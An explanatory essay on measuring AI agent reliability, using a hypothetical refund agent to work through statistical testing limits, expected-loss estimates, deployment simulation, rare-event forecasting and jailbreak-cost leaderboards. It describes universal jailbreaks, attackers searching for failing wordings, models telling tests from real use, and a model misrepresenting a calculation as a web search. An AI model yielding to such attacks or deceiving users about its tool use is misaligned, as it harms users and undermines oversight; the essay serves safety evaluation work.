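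A long run of passes can even become a reason for doubt. Salako and Zhao consider an assessor who is 75% confident, before testing, that a program fails no more than once in 100,000 uses, and who wants to show that it fails less than once in 10,000. If the assessor also thinks the test results might be strongly correlated, passes raise the guaranteed level of confidence for a while and then lower it. Salako and Zhao explain that the test cases may be unusually easy, or the checking procedure may be missing failures, and either would account for an endless series of passes as well as a safe program would. In some of their scenarios, a few isolated failures leave the assessor more confident than none would, provided enough successes follow. This is a good reason to plant known failures among the refund agent's logs, since catching them shows that the test can produce a fail.

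### Failure rates that no test can reach

At ten cents a trial, 30,000 trials would cost the shop $3,000, so it can afford to test for both of its limits. Halving a limit doubles the cost. A system might handle a million conversations a year and have to meet the target in Buhl and colleagues' sketch, a chance below one in ten million per year of causing a catastrophe. Its tolerable rate would be one in ten trillion per conversation. Showing this by the rule of three would take 30 trillion clean trials and cost $3 trillion.

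Researchers reached this conclusion about conventional software in 1993. Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour mission, or about one failure every ten billion hours on average. Engineers who tested one copy would wait over a million years, on average, to see it fail. With 10,000 copies running at the same time, they would still wait 114 years. Littlewood and Strigini calculated what an observer with no prior knowledge of a program can predict from a period without failures. If the program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, there is an even chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failing. To have an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the observer would first have to see the program run for a billion hours without failing.

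Butler and Finelli found one exception, which matters for AI agents. Engineers can test a system that receives few inputs in real life much faster than it will run. If a program acts once a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, they can simulate the necessary history in 16 days. The refund agent is closer to this case than to a flight controller that acts ten times a second, because its failures depend on the number of conversations and the shop can run thousands of them in parallel. But Butler and Finelli add that testers must also check whether each answer was right, which often takes longer than producing it. In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agree that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, but say that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the test equipment and the procedure for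 judging results are completely trustworthy.

Finding and repairing faults doesn't overcome the limit either, because common faults show up early in testing and those that remain are rare and take a long time to find. Littlewood and Strigini analysed the testing of a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures and repairs, the total testing time was 22 times the average time to the next failure, and after 130 it was 70 times. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

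Combining two imperfect protections does not reduce the number of tests needed either. Suppose the agent tries to change the wrong bank account once in 1,000 conversations, and a second model fails to stop one such attempt in 100. The shop can multiply these rates and claim one wrong change in 100,000 only if the second model is no more likely to err on the requests that confuse the agent. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini give part of the reason: some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, the next is more likely to fail on it too. The shop would therefore have to test the agent and its checker together, and showing the combined rate would take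 as many trials as before.

People have drawn opposite conclusions from these results. Some safety engineers think it is pointless to demand probabilities for design faults. Others have used the 1993 argument to defend aviation regulators, who certify software by how developers built it. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level, even though it states that such testing can hardly demonstrate very high reliability. Littlewood and Strigini reject both conclusions. They also deny having set a universal limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses, and say that what anyone can show depends on the system and the testing budget.

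They do think that designers should avoid needing more reliability than anyone can demonstrate. In 1993 they cited British nuclear guidelines that barred engineers from ever assuming that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so any further reduction in risk had to come from separate protection. For an AI agent, the simplest such protection is a login that lacks the dangerous permission, as with the opening-hours agent.

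### Adding evidence from before the test

The rule of three does not use anything the shop knew before the first trial. A Bayesian assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes how plausible each possible failure rate is, and gives more weight to the rates that best predict the test results. The assessor can then state directly, for example, that there is a 95% probability that the agent is within its limit. Choosing the prior is difficult because few people can honestly say how plausible every failure rate is.

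Conservative Bayesian inference asks for much less. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, and the method then uses the least favourable prior consistent with that statement. Suppose the shop can defend just one claim about critical failures: with probability θ, the agent wrongly changes bank details no more than once in 100,000 conversations. The least favourable prior places all of θ at exactly one in 100,000. It places the rest just above the limit of one in 10,000, because a bad agent that barely exceeds the limit is the kind most likely to get through a test unnoticed. After n clean trials, the shop's confidence that the agent is within its limit is at least

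$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-b)^n},$$

where ε is one in 100,000 and b is one in 10,000. The number of trials needed varies enormously with θ.

| Confidence before testing (θ) | Clean trials needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 57,100 |
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 75% | 20,500 |
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 95% | 0 |

An optimistic manager can therefore skip more than 20,000 trials by raising θ from 50% to 90%, and at 95% he needn't test at all. Littlewood and Strigini illustrate this objection with another example. An observer who concludes, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that a program has an even chance of running for a million hours must have put that chance at about 46% before the test, so the test raised it by only about four percentage points.

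Salako and Muhammad show that even a prior that looks neutral can greatly reduce the number of tests required. With a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, 4,602 uses without a failure are enough for a 99% chance that the next 46 will also be free of failures. When they kept only a few facts about that prior and assumed the worst about everything else, the requirement rose to 46,861. The full uniform prior therefore cut the requirement by about nine-tenths, and all of that reduction depended on the prior's exact shape, which an assessor would rarely have evidence for. They acknowledge that the partial prior will also strongly influence the result when the target is extremely demanding.

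Under this method, if the shop states only θ, a single failure reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero, and no later success can restore it. This happens because the least favourable prior is then one in which a good agent never fails. The failure rules out that agent, so only bad agents remain. The shop would face this problem in its serious class, where it has already seen a disclosure. To raise its guaranteed confidence above zero, it would also need evidence of a limit on how good the agent could be, for example that no agent of this type discloses data less than once in a million conversations.

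*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* defends the use of priors against people who prefer a cautious upper bound, arguing that caution can backfire when somebody uses the bound in a later calculation or decision, and that it is better to be candid about all the available information. Leaving out real knowledge also affects the verdict. For example, if the shop treated its bound of 0.1% for the refund agent as a forecast, it would expect 1,000 wrongly changed accounts a year, although nothing it has seen suggests a number like that.

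The objection about priors is still serious for AI agents, because evidence for a high θ is hard to find. Good results with earlier systems are weaker evidence than people tend to think. Suppose a shop started with no opinion about its way of building agents, and all five of its previous agents had met the target. Under a formula that Littlewood and Strigini use, the next agent would have a six in seven chance, or about 86%, of meeting it too. The shop would also need to believe that the new model resembles the old ones, and to know that each earlier agent really did fail less than once in 100,000 conversations, which takes about 300,000 clean conversations per agent.

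A prior is easier to defend when it depends on something other than the model. Suppose a conventional program refuses to change bank details until the customer enters a code sent to their phone. Engineers can read that program and test it separately from the model, and a sceptical reviewer can check their work. The shop could then report the required number of trials for several values of θ, so that a reviewer who trusts the program less can see how much more testing to ask for.

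## From a failure rate in testing to harm in use

To judge whether a failure rate is tolerable, the shop needs to know how much harm it would cause in a year of real use. It can estimate this by multiplying five numbers:

$$\text{expected yearly loss} = N \times q \times p \times h \times L,$$

where N is the number of conversations a year, q is the share of them in which the failure could happen, p is how often the agent fails in those cases, h is the chance that a failure does damage, and L is the average size of the damage. Testing the agent supplies only p. N and q together make up the exposure, and the shop has to get them from its own records.

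The shop's figures of $20, $5,000 and $50,000 per failure already combine h and L. A wrong bank account may cost nothing if the customer notices before any money moves, so the $50,000 is an average of harmless cases and much more expensive ones. If the shop sent customers a message after every change and they caught half the mistakes in time, the expected loss would halve even if the agent didn't improve.

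### The refund agent's yearly losses

This table applies the results of the 3,000 trials to 1,000,000 conversations a year. The last column uses the upper bound on each failure rate instead of the observed rate.

| Failure class | Failures in testing | Yearly failures at the observed rate | Yearly loss at the observed rate | Yearly loss at the upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 24 | 8,000 | $160,000 | $225,000 |
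| Serious | 1 | 333 | $1.7 million | $7.9 million |
| Critical | 0 | 0 | $0 | $50 million |

Most of the uncertainty comes from wrongly changed bank details, a class of failure that nobody has observed. These failures might cost nothing, but the test cannot rule out a loss of $50 million, which is an upper bound and not a forecast. The cost of wrong refunds is known fairly well, and eliminating them all would save the shop only about $160,000. More testing would therefore be most useful for changes to bank details. For $3,000, the shop could run the 30,000 trials that its critical criterion requires, and if the agent made no critical failures, the upper bound would fall to $5 million.

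The same calculation can be used to check the acceptance criteria. An agent exactly at its three limits would lose $200,000 a year through minor failures, $2.5 million through serious ones and $5 million through critical ones. The limit on critical failures, one in 10,000, is the strictest but permits the largest loss, which an owner might not notice from the percentages alone.

### When the test mix differs from real use

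These estimates assume that the test conversations mirror real ones. Suppose that 1% of real conversations, or 10,000 a year, are requests to change bank details, and that the agent can make a critical mistake only during such a request. If the test had the same mix, just 30 of its 3,000 trials involved bank details. Thirty clean trials cannot rule out a failure rate of about 10% per request, so the upper bound is again roughly 1,000 wrong changes a year and a loss of $50 million. With the same overall result of no critical failures in 3,000 trials, the bound on the loss would be $5 million if 300 of the trials had involved bank details, and about $130 million if only ten had.

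The shop can therefore focus its testing on the riskiest requests. If it ran 3,000 trials, all of them bank requests, and saw no failures, it could rule out more than about ten wrong changes a year, or $500,000. But it would first have to make sure that the agent couldn't change bank details in any other conversation, for example by having a conventional program block the change.

Yu and colleagues recommend a similar correction for published safety tests. They multiply the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by the prevalence of such requests, meaning how common they are in real use:

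$$\text{calibrated frequency} = (1 - \text{refusal rate}) \times \text{prevalence}.$$

The paper applies this formula to Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. The refusal rates come from AIR 2024, a test based on government regulations and company policies, and the prevalences come from WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations. Comparison with the appendix shows that the paper's main table swaps the refusal rates and results for violence and sexual content, so its values for those categories don't follow from the formula. The corrected values are as follows.

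| Category | Refusal rate in the test | Share of real queries | Expected unrefused requests per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1.1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 6.9 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 120 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 1,150 |

The error matters because it makes the frequency for violence nearly ten times too high, which puts violence at the top of the printed table. The correction doesn't affect the paper's main point. The model's failure rate in testing is about nine times as high for sexual content as for self-harm, but failures involving sexual content are expected to be about 1,000 times as frequent in use.

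The method assumes that the model fails on real requests as often as on test requests in the same category, which may be wrong if the test prompts are unusually blunt or devious. WildChat's users may differ from other chatbot users, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. The frequency of failures also doesn't measure their harm, since one answered request about self-harm could matter more than hundreds of explicit stories.

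The number of users can affect harm as much as the mix of requests does. Yu and colleagues tested how chatbots respond to teenagers with mental health problems. They found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate replies in 12.5% of cases involving suicide attempts, but they estimated about 14 times as much potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT.

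### From a 0.6% failure rate to a sum of money

Yu and colleagues also estimate what one failure rate would cost a platform with 1,000 daily users. In HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, GPT-4 Turbo reproduced copyrighted material in about 0.6% of attempts when the request included a jailbreak, which is wording designed to get round a model's refusals.

| Step | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
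| Queries a year | 3.65 million | Ten a day from each user |
| Share that use a jailbreak to get copyrighted text | 1% | All jailbreak attempts in WildChat |
| Failure rate on those queries | 0.6% | HarmBench |
| Chance that a failure leads to a payment | 0.2% | US copyright lawsuits divided by takedown notices |
| Typical payment | $31,591 | US court awards from 2011 to 2020 |

Multiplying the first three numbers gives 219 failures a year. Applying the fourth leaves fewer than one failure every two years that leads to a payment, and the expected liability is about $14,000 a year. The paper rounds every step to a power or half-power of ten and gets about $10,000.

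Several of these estimates are weak. No figure exists for the share of jailbreaks that seek copyrighted text, so the paper counts all jailbreaks, which probably makes the result too high, though it also leaves out people who ask for such text without a jailbreak. The estimated chance of payment may also be too high, because a takedown notice means the owner has already found the copy, whereas most chatbot replies are private.

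The choice of average has a larger effect. The paper uses the average of the logarithms of the awards, which reflects a typical award but gives little weight to the few very large ones. To predict total losses, the platform needs the ordinary average. If the awards follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the spread reported in the paper implies an ordinary average of roughly $400,000, which raises the expected liability to about $180,000 a year.

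Some researchers object to this approach because AI failures often arise from the way people, software and institutions interact, and such failures don't behave like parts that break at random. Yu and colleagues reply that nuclear and aviation engineers also treat their risk estimates as incomplete, and use them to compare orders of magnitude and find the factors that matter most. Their example supports that limited use, because the choice of average changes the answer about thirteenfold. A platform would therefore gain little from measuring the 0.6% more precisely before looking at the awards.

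### Replaying past conversations

A developer that already has users can avoid much of the guesswork about the mix of requests by taking its test cases from real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), published in June, describes a method called Deployment Simulation that does this:

1. OpenAI picks random user messages from recent conversations with an existing model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and deletes the rest.
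2. The candidate model, the one awaiting release, writes the next reply.
3. An automated auditor searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Another model, with fixed grading instructions, measures how often each known kind occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After the release, OpenAI applies the same grading to real conversations and compares the results with the forecast.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. OpenAI removed identifying information and used only chats from people who let it use their data to improve models. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content and deceiving users about tools.

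The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, which for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would mean predicting 15 or about 7. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the full paper on the method by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, also examines 13 cases in which a rate changed by at least half after a release. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts did so in 7.

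For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than the simpler forecast that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It did better mainly where rates changed substantially, which is when a developer most needs a warning. But it also made some large errors. It predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator, while presenting this as a search, in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies. The real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. If the forecast for the refund agent's minor failures were too low by the same factor, a predicted loss of $160,000 would turn out to be $3.4 million. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the real product, and estimate that with a perfect match, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5.

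Replaying real conversations also makes a test harder for a model to recognise. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell real use from tests, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and almost 100% of traditional evaluations as tests. This removes an important reason to expect the model to behave differently in a simulation, but doesn't prove that it behaves identically.

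Agents are harder to replay because they act on outside systems. If the refund shop replayed last month's conversations with its real payment software, it might issue the same refunds twice. To avoid this problem, OpenAI had another model imitate the tools, using the original conversation, the code from that time, and records of past tool responses. When a model was given a real run and a simulated one and had to pick the real one, it chose wrongly 49.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% when the imitator lacked this information. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many higher-severity flags as GPT-5.6 Sol in simulated coding tasks.

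The method's main weakness is that past conversations may not represent new uses. If the refund shop's customers have always had to phone to change their bank details, its chat records will contain few such requests, and replaying them would reveal little about an agent newly allowed to make those changes. Williams and colleagues also left out business customers and conversations with attached files. They regenerated only one reply per conversation, so their forecasts may miss problems that build up over several turns.

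OpenAI also does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million conversations.

Outsiders can't replay a company's private conversations, but Williams and colleagues found that WildChat, a public dataset of chatbot conversations, is a usable substitute. Forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent OpenAI data. An external auditor could therefore roughly estimate a chatbot's failure rates, although nobody has shown that this works for agents.

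### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* that, at a large enough scale, failures nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent in use. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to predict such failures from a small test, even if none occur in it.

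Their method uses the fact that a model can answer the same message differently each time. A message that the refund agent handles safely in one test might make it reveal an address once in 10,000 attempts. The researchers call this chance the message's elicitation probability. Evaluators can estimate it by sending the message many times or, for one specific reply, calculate it from the probabilities that the model gives each successive piece of text. They can then rank messages by how likely each is to cause a failure, even if every observed reply was safe.

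The next step is to see how the highest probabilities grow with the number of messages. Suppose that one of the shop's test messages in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-4}$. With ten times as many messages, the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Jones and colleagues found that it often keeps shrinking by about the same proportion, which would give the shop this forecast:

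| Share of messages | Elicitation probability of at least | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 464 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

In a year with a million conversations, the shop should therefore expect roughly one message with at least a 1 in 15 chance of making the agent reveal an address. In practice, the researchers fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test:

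$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p), \qquad \ln S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b,$$

where p is a message's elicitation probability, ψ is its score, S(ψ) is the share of messages with a higher score, and a and b describe the line. Extending the line until S equals 1/n gives the forecast for the riskiest of n messages. Many small probabilities can also add up to a high overall risk even if no single message is especially dangerous.

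Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the results for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across several test sizes, 72% of the forecasts for the single riskiest request were that accurate. The average error was a factor of about 50, which suggests that some forecasts were far off. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

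Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they encourage a developer to release an unsafe system. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) therefore proposes a way of scoring estimates that can penalise underestimates more heavily.

In the experiments, the forecasts extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, and the test and deployment requests came from the same source. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on real messages marked as toxic and measured the chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the riskiest messages was too low for all eleven models they tested. They show that forecasts can be too low when real use includes a rare, dangerous kind of input that the sample lacks. If one customer in 50,000 writes about a dead relative's account, a test of 1,000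 messages will probably include no such case, and its ten highest scores may not indicate how the agent would respond to one. They propose training the model so that its worst failures become easier to predict. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60.

Other researchers directly estimate the probability of rare outputs for a given message. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show why sampling one reply per message is not enough. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when each was sent once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when each was sent 10,000 times.

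To avoid collecting that many replies, they alter the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that fails much more often. They then correct for the change by giving each failure less weight. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a certain harmful reply, that reply counts as one-thousandth of a failure. This technique, called importance sampling, let them estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 replies. They also found that harmless rewording could change a request's risk by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording may be far off for another.

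Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) used a related technique in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* to estimate the probability of events as rare as one in a billion, and checked the results against independent estimates. They tested two small models and treated the input as fixed. Even if the technique works equally well on larger models, the shop would still need to know which messages its customers will send.

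### When losses arrive together

Two agents with the same expected yearly loss can pose very different risks to the shop, depending on whether their failures are spread out or clustered. At the observed rate, the refund agent reveals another customer's data 333 times a year, or slightly less than once a day. If these disclosures were independent, the worst day in a typical year would have about five of them and cost the shop $25,000.

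But the agent might disclose nothing until an update to the order software mixes up customer records, and then make all 333 disclosures in one day. The yearly loss is still $1.7 million, but the shop may not have that much available at once. And if such a day comes once a year and the shop runs all its trials in one afternoon, it will almost certainly miss the problem.

AI agents are more prone to this than human staff. Thirty clerks are unlikely to misread the same record in the same way, but copies of one model with the same instructions may well do so. Researchers call the wider problem algorithmic monoculture. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan formalised it in 2021 and showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each organisation using it but leave society worse off, because everyone makes the same mistakes.

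*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how strongly models' errors correlate on forecasting questions. The correlation was 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. Ten copies were therefore equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten different models to about 2.2.

The shop may thus gain less protection than it hopes by sending half its conversations to another company's model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions, although some answers may have leaked into the models' training data. In a programming experiment in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a majority vote among five models improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent.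 *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns against judging diversity by the number of providers and recommends measuring how the models fail. None of these experiments involved refunds, so the shop would have to run both models on its own cases to find out how often they fail together.

The shop can limit the damage on the worst day without knowing how likely that day is. It handles about 2,740 conversations a day, and a fault that changed bank details in every one could cost $137 million. Since only about 27 customers a day ask for such a change, the payment software could stop after 50 changes and wait for a person to investigate. That would limit the day's loss from this fault to about $2.5 million.

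## Failures that an attacker can search for

The estimates of the refund agent's yearly losses assume that customers run into its failures by accident. A fraudster who wants the agent to redirect other people's refunds will keep trying until it does, so a low failure rate only makes his search longer.

Suppose the agent wrongly changes a customer's bank details once in 100,000 requests. If p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

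$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 10% |
| 69,000 | 50% |
| 300,000 | 95% |

The last row is the rule of three in reverse. If a script can send requests for a cent each, the fraudster can spend $3,000 and be almost sure of success, while one wrong change costs the shop $50,000 on average. The search takes far fewer attempts when failures are more common. If a model answered one restricted query in 20, the ceiling in xAI's framework, 14 attempts would give an attacker about an even chance of getting an answer.

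The formula covers only the first success. What the fraudster can do next depends on how the failures are spread across different wordings. Every request might have the same one-in-100,000 chance of working, so repeating a successful message would be no better than writing a new one. Or one wording in 100,000 might work nearly every time while the rest never do. Tests on random requests would show the same failure rate in both cases, but in the second the fraudster can reuse the wording on other customers or sell it. Even a wording that works half the time would give him about 50 accounts in his next 100 attempts, while accidental failures at a rate of one in 100,000 would affect only about ten accounts in a million requests.

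An attacker can also learn from failed attempts. Suppose an attack succeeds only if three separate things go wrong, each with a one in 50 chance. Guessing blindly would take 125,000 attempts on average. If the agent's replies reveal which parts have worked, the attacker can keep those and search for the next, which would take only about 150 attempts in total. Blocking an account after 20 suspicious requests would force the blind guesser to open thousands of accounts, but the attacker who learns would need about eight.

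### What to measure instead

When people search for failures, it is more useful to know how much effort it takes to find an attack, how widely the attack works, how much harmful help it yields, and how quickly the developer detects and blocks it.

Testers often report the effort of finding an attack in hours. According to The Decoder, the UK's AI Security Institute took six hours to develop an attack on GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request in its test. But only the first attacker has to spend those hours. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that a published attack on an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so anyone who had read about the attack could find it with almost no effort.

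A serious crime usually takes many steps, so a jailbreak that works on only one question may be of little use to an attacker. A universal jailbreak is more serious because it works across a whole class of harmful requests. Anthropic has proposed a draft severity scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking. It combines breadth with three other scores: how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how easily the attacker can turn it into a working attack, and how easily the attacker can obtain it. The levels run from 0 to 4, and each is several times more serious than the one below. A technique that adds nothing to existing tools is rated 0 regardless of its other scores.

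Anthropic allows graders to raise the level when no fix is near, although the speed of repair isn't one of the four scores. Delays in repair can begin before anyone at a developer has read the report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that many developers have no official channel for reporting jailbreaks. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

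### FAR.AI's leaderboard

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, July 2026), published by the research non-profit FAR.AI, ranks four leading models by the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. The team combined 67 known building blocks into 1,500 attacks and ran them against each model. A program assembled 1,000 of the attacks at random, and an experienced tester designed the other 500. The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. The team counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on at least three quarters of the requests in any one domain.

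| Model | Universal, from 1,000 random attacks | Universal, from 500 expert attacks | Total | Estimated cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

A random search reveals little about how well a skilled attacker would do. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal, compared with 6% of the random ones. Even these results leave out much of what a determined person could do, because the expert hadn't tailored the attacks to any particular model and none of the attacks adapted to a model's replies.

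The $14,200 is a lower bound on the average cost of a successful attack, calculated with the rule of three, and it depends heavily on how much testing FAR.AI did. If the team had run ten times as many attacks on the same models without success, the bound would have been about ten times as high. Even if the average cost were exactly $14,200, an attacker would have about a 10% chance of success after spending a tenth of that. FAR.AI calculated the $58 more simply, by dividing its spending by the number of jailbreaks found. Using the method behind the lower bound, Timm and colleagues put the cost for Grok 4.5 at between $102 and $206 in the four domains where they broke it, which is still far below $14,200.

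The automated grader is a bigger concern. People who checked 600 responses found that it had missed 23.6% of the successful attacks, and 33% of those in biology. If the misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked on every biological request would appear to work on only 67% and would not count as universal. They can't be spread that evenly, because the team found ten universal biological jailbreaks on the older Grok 4.3. Still, finding none on Grok 4.5 is weaker evidence that none exist than it seems. The zeros for Claude and GPT are more convincing, because human reviewers found no successful attacks in 200 responses from earlier versions of those models.

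FAR.AI also published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. It requires developers to use reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards so that no known or easily found attack of the listed types can reliably extract practical help with the five kinds of threat. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch post, notes that anyone could find the building blocks of some successful attacks online in about fifteen minutes. Other companies already use the necessary defences, so a model that fails the standard is behind its competitors. But the standard doesn't cover other kinds of harm or attacks that adapt to their target, so meeting it is only a minimum requirement.

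The case of GPT-5.6 Sol shows that this is far from proof of security. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, mention a universal jailbreak that got the model to help with cyberattacks. The security vendor Penligent reports that, according to OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6, the AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch. OpenAI fixed those, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

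### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

On December 1, 2026, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched a newer ranking that relies on rates. The index combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless ones that it answers, giving more weight to refusals (Artificial Analysis, *Toward a safer future*, 2026). The score draws on five evaluations. One is adapted from the 500 expert-written prompts in *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), and another tests whether a model still refuses when faced with common adversarial techniques.

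The index is useful for comparing how models handle a fixed set of requests, but it doesn't measure how much an attacker would have to spend to find a request that works, or how soon the developer would notice. It covers harms that almost everyone condemns, such as weapons and child abuse, and leaves privacy, manipulation and harmful tool use for later versions, so the refund shop could learn little from it about leaked addresses or wrongly changed bank details. Artificial Analysis tests openly available models without separate safety filters, so a company that adds its own filters to such a model may get better results than the index indicates.

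### From red-team hours to yearly harm

Neither ranking tells a developer whether its safeguards are good enough. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* states that there is no agreed way to judge this. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, propose one method, building on the five steps in the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*. Their hypothetical developer wants to show that an AI assistant adds less than a chosen amount of expected harm each year:

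1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what someone attempting the crime would need to ask.
2. A red team, people paid to get past the safeguards, tries to obtain answers. The developer records how long each member takes and grades the answers from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as those from the same model without safeguards).
3. A separate team measures how long it takes to get back in after an account ban, and the developer adds that time.
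4. The developer combines the results into a curve that gives the time needed to obtain any number of answers.
5. Experts estimate how many people attempt the crime each year, how long they persist, how likely they are to succeed in that time, and how much damage a success does.
6. The developer uses the curve to work out how much of each person's time would go on evading the safeguards, and recalculates the chance of success.

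The harm that the assistant adds is then

$$\text{added yearly harm} = a \times D \times (p_{\text{guarded}} - p_{\text{none}}),$$

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from a successful one, and the two probabilities are the average chances of success with the guarded assistant and with no assistant. (The paper's printed formula for the second case uses the success rate of the unguarded assistant, apparently by mistake.)

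Suppose 50 people a year each spend 100 days on an attack that would do $100 million of damage. If evading the safeguards takes 60 of those days, each person has the same chance of success as someone who has an assistant without safeguards for 40 days.

| Situation | Chance of success per attempt | Expected yearly harm |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.1% | $5 million |
| Assistant without safeguards | 1% | $50 million |
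| Assistant with safeguards | 0.2% | $10 million |

The guarded assistant adds $5 million a year, which the developer can compare with its risk tolerance. Only the 60-day figure comes from the red team. Almost everything else comes from expert judgement, and Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It covers only novices with less than $30,000, so the developer would need a separate argument for skilled or well-funded groups.

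The argument seems weakest after somebody shares a universal jailbreak, because the 60 days then shrink to almost nothing for everyone. Clymer and colleagues anticipate this by having their developer keep testing after release and promise to fix the safeguards or restrict access within a month. In their simulation, the risk takes three months to exceed the limit after such a jailbreak appears, so a month is soon enough. But they assume in the simulation that the news doesn't attract more attempts, and in the underlying model that people gain nothing from getting more than a fixed number of answers a day.

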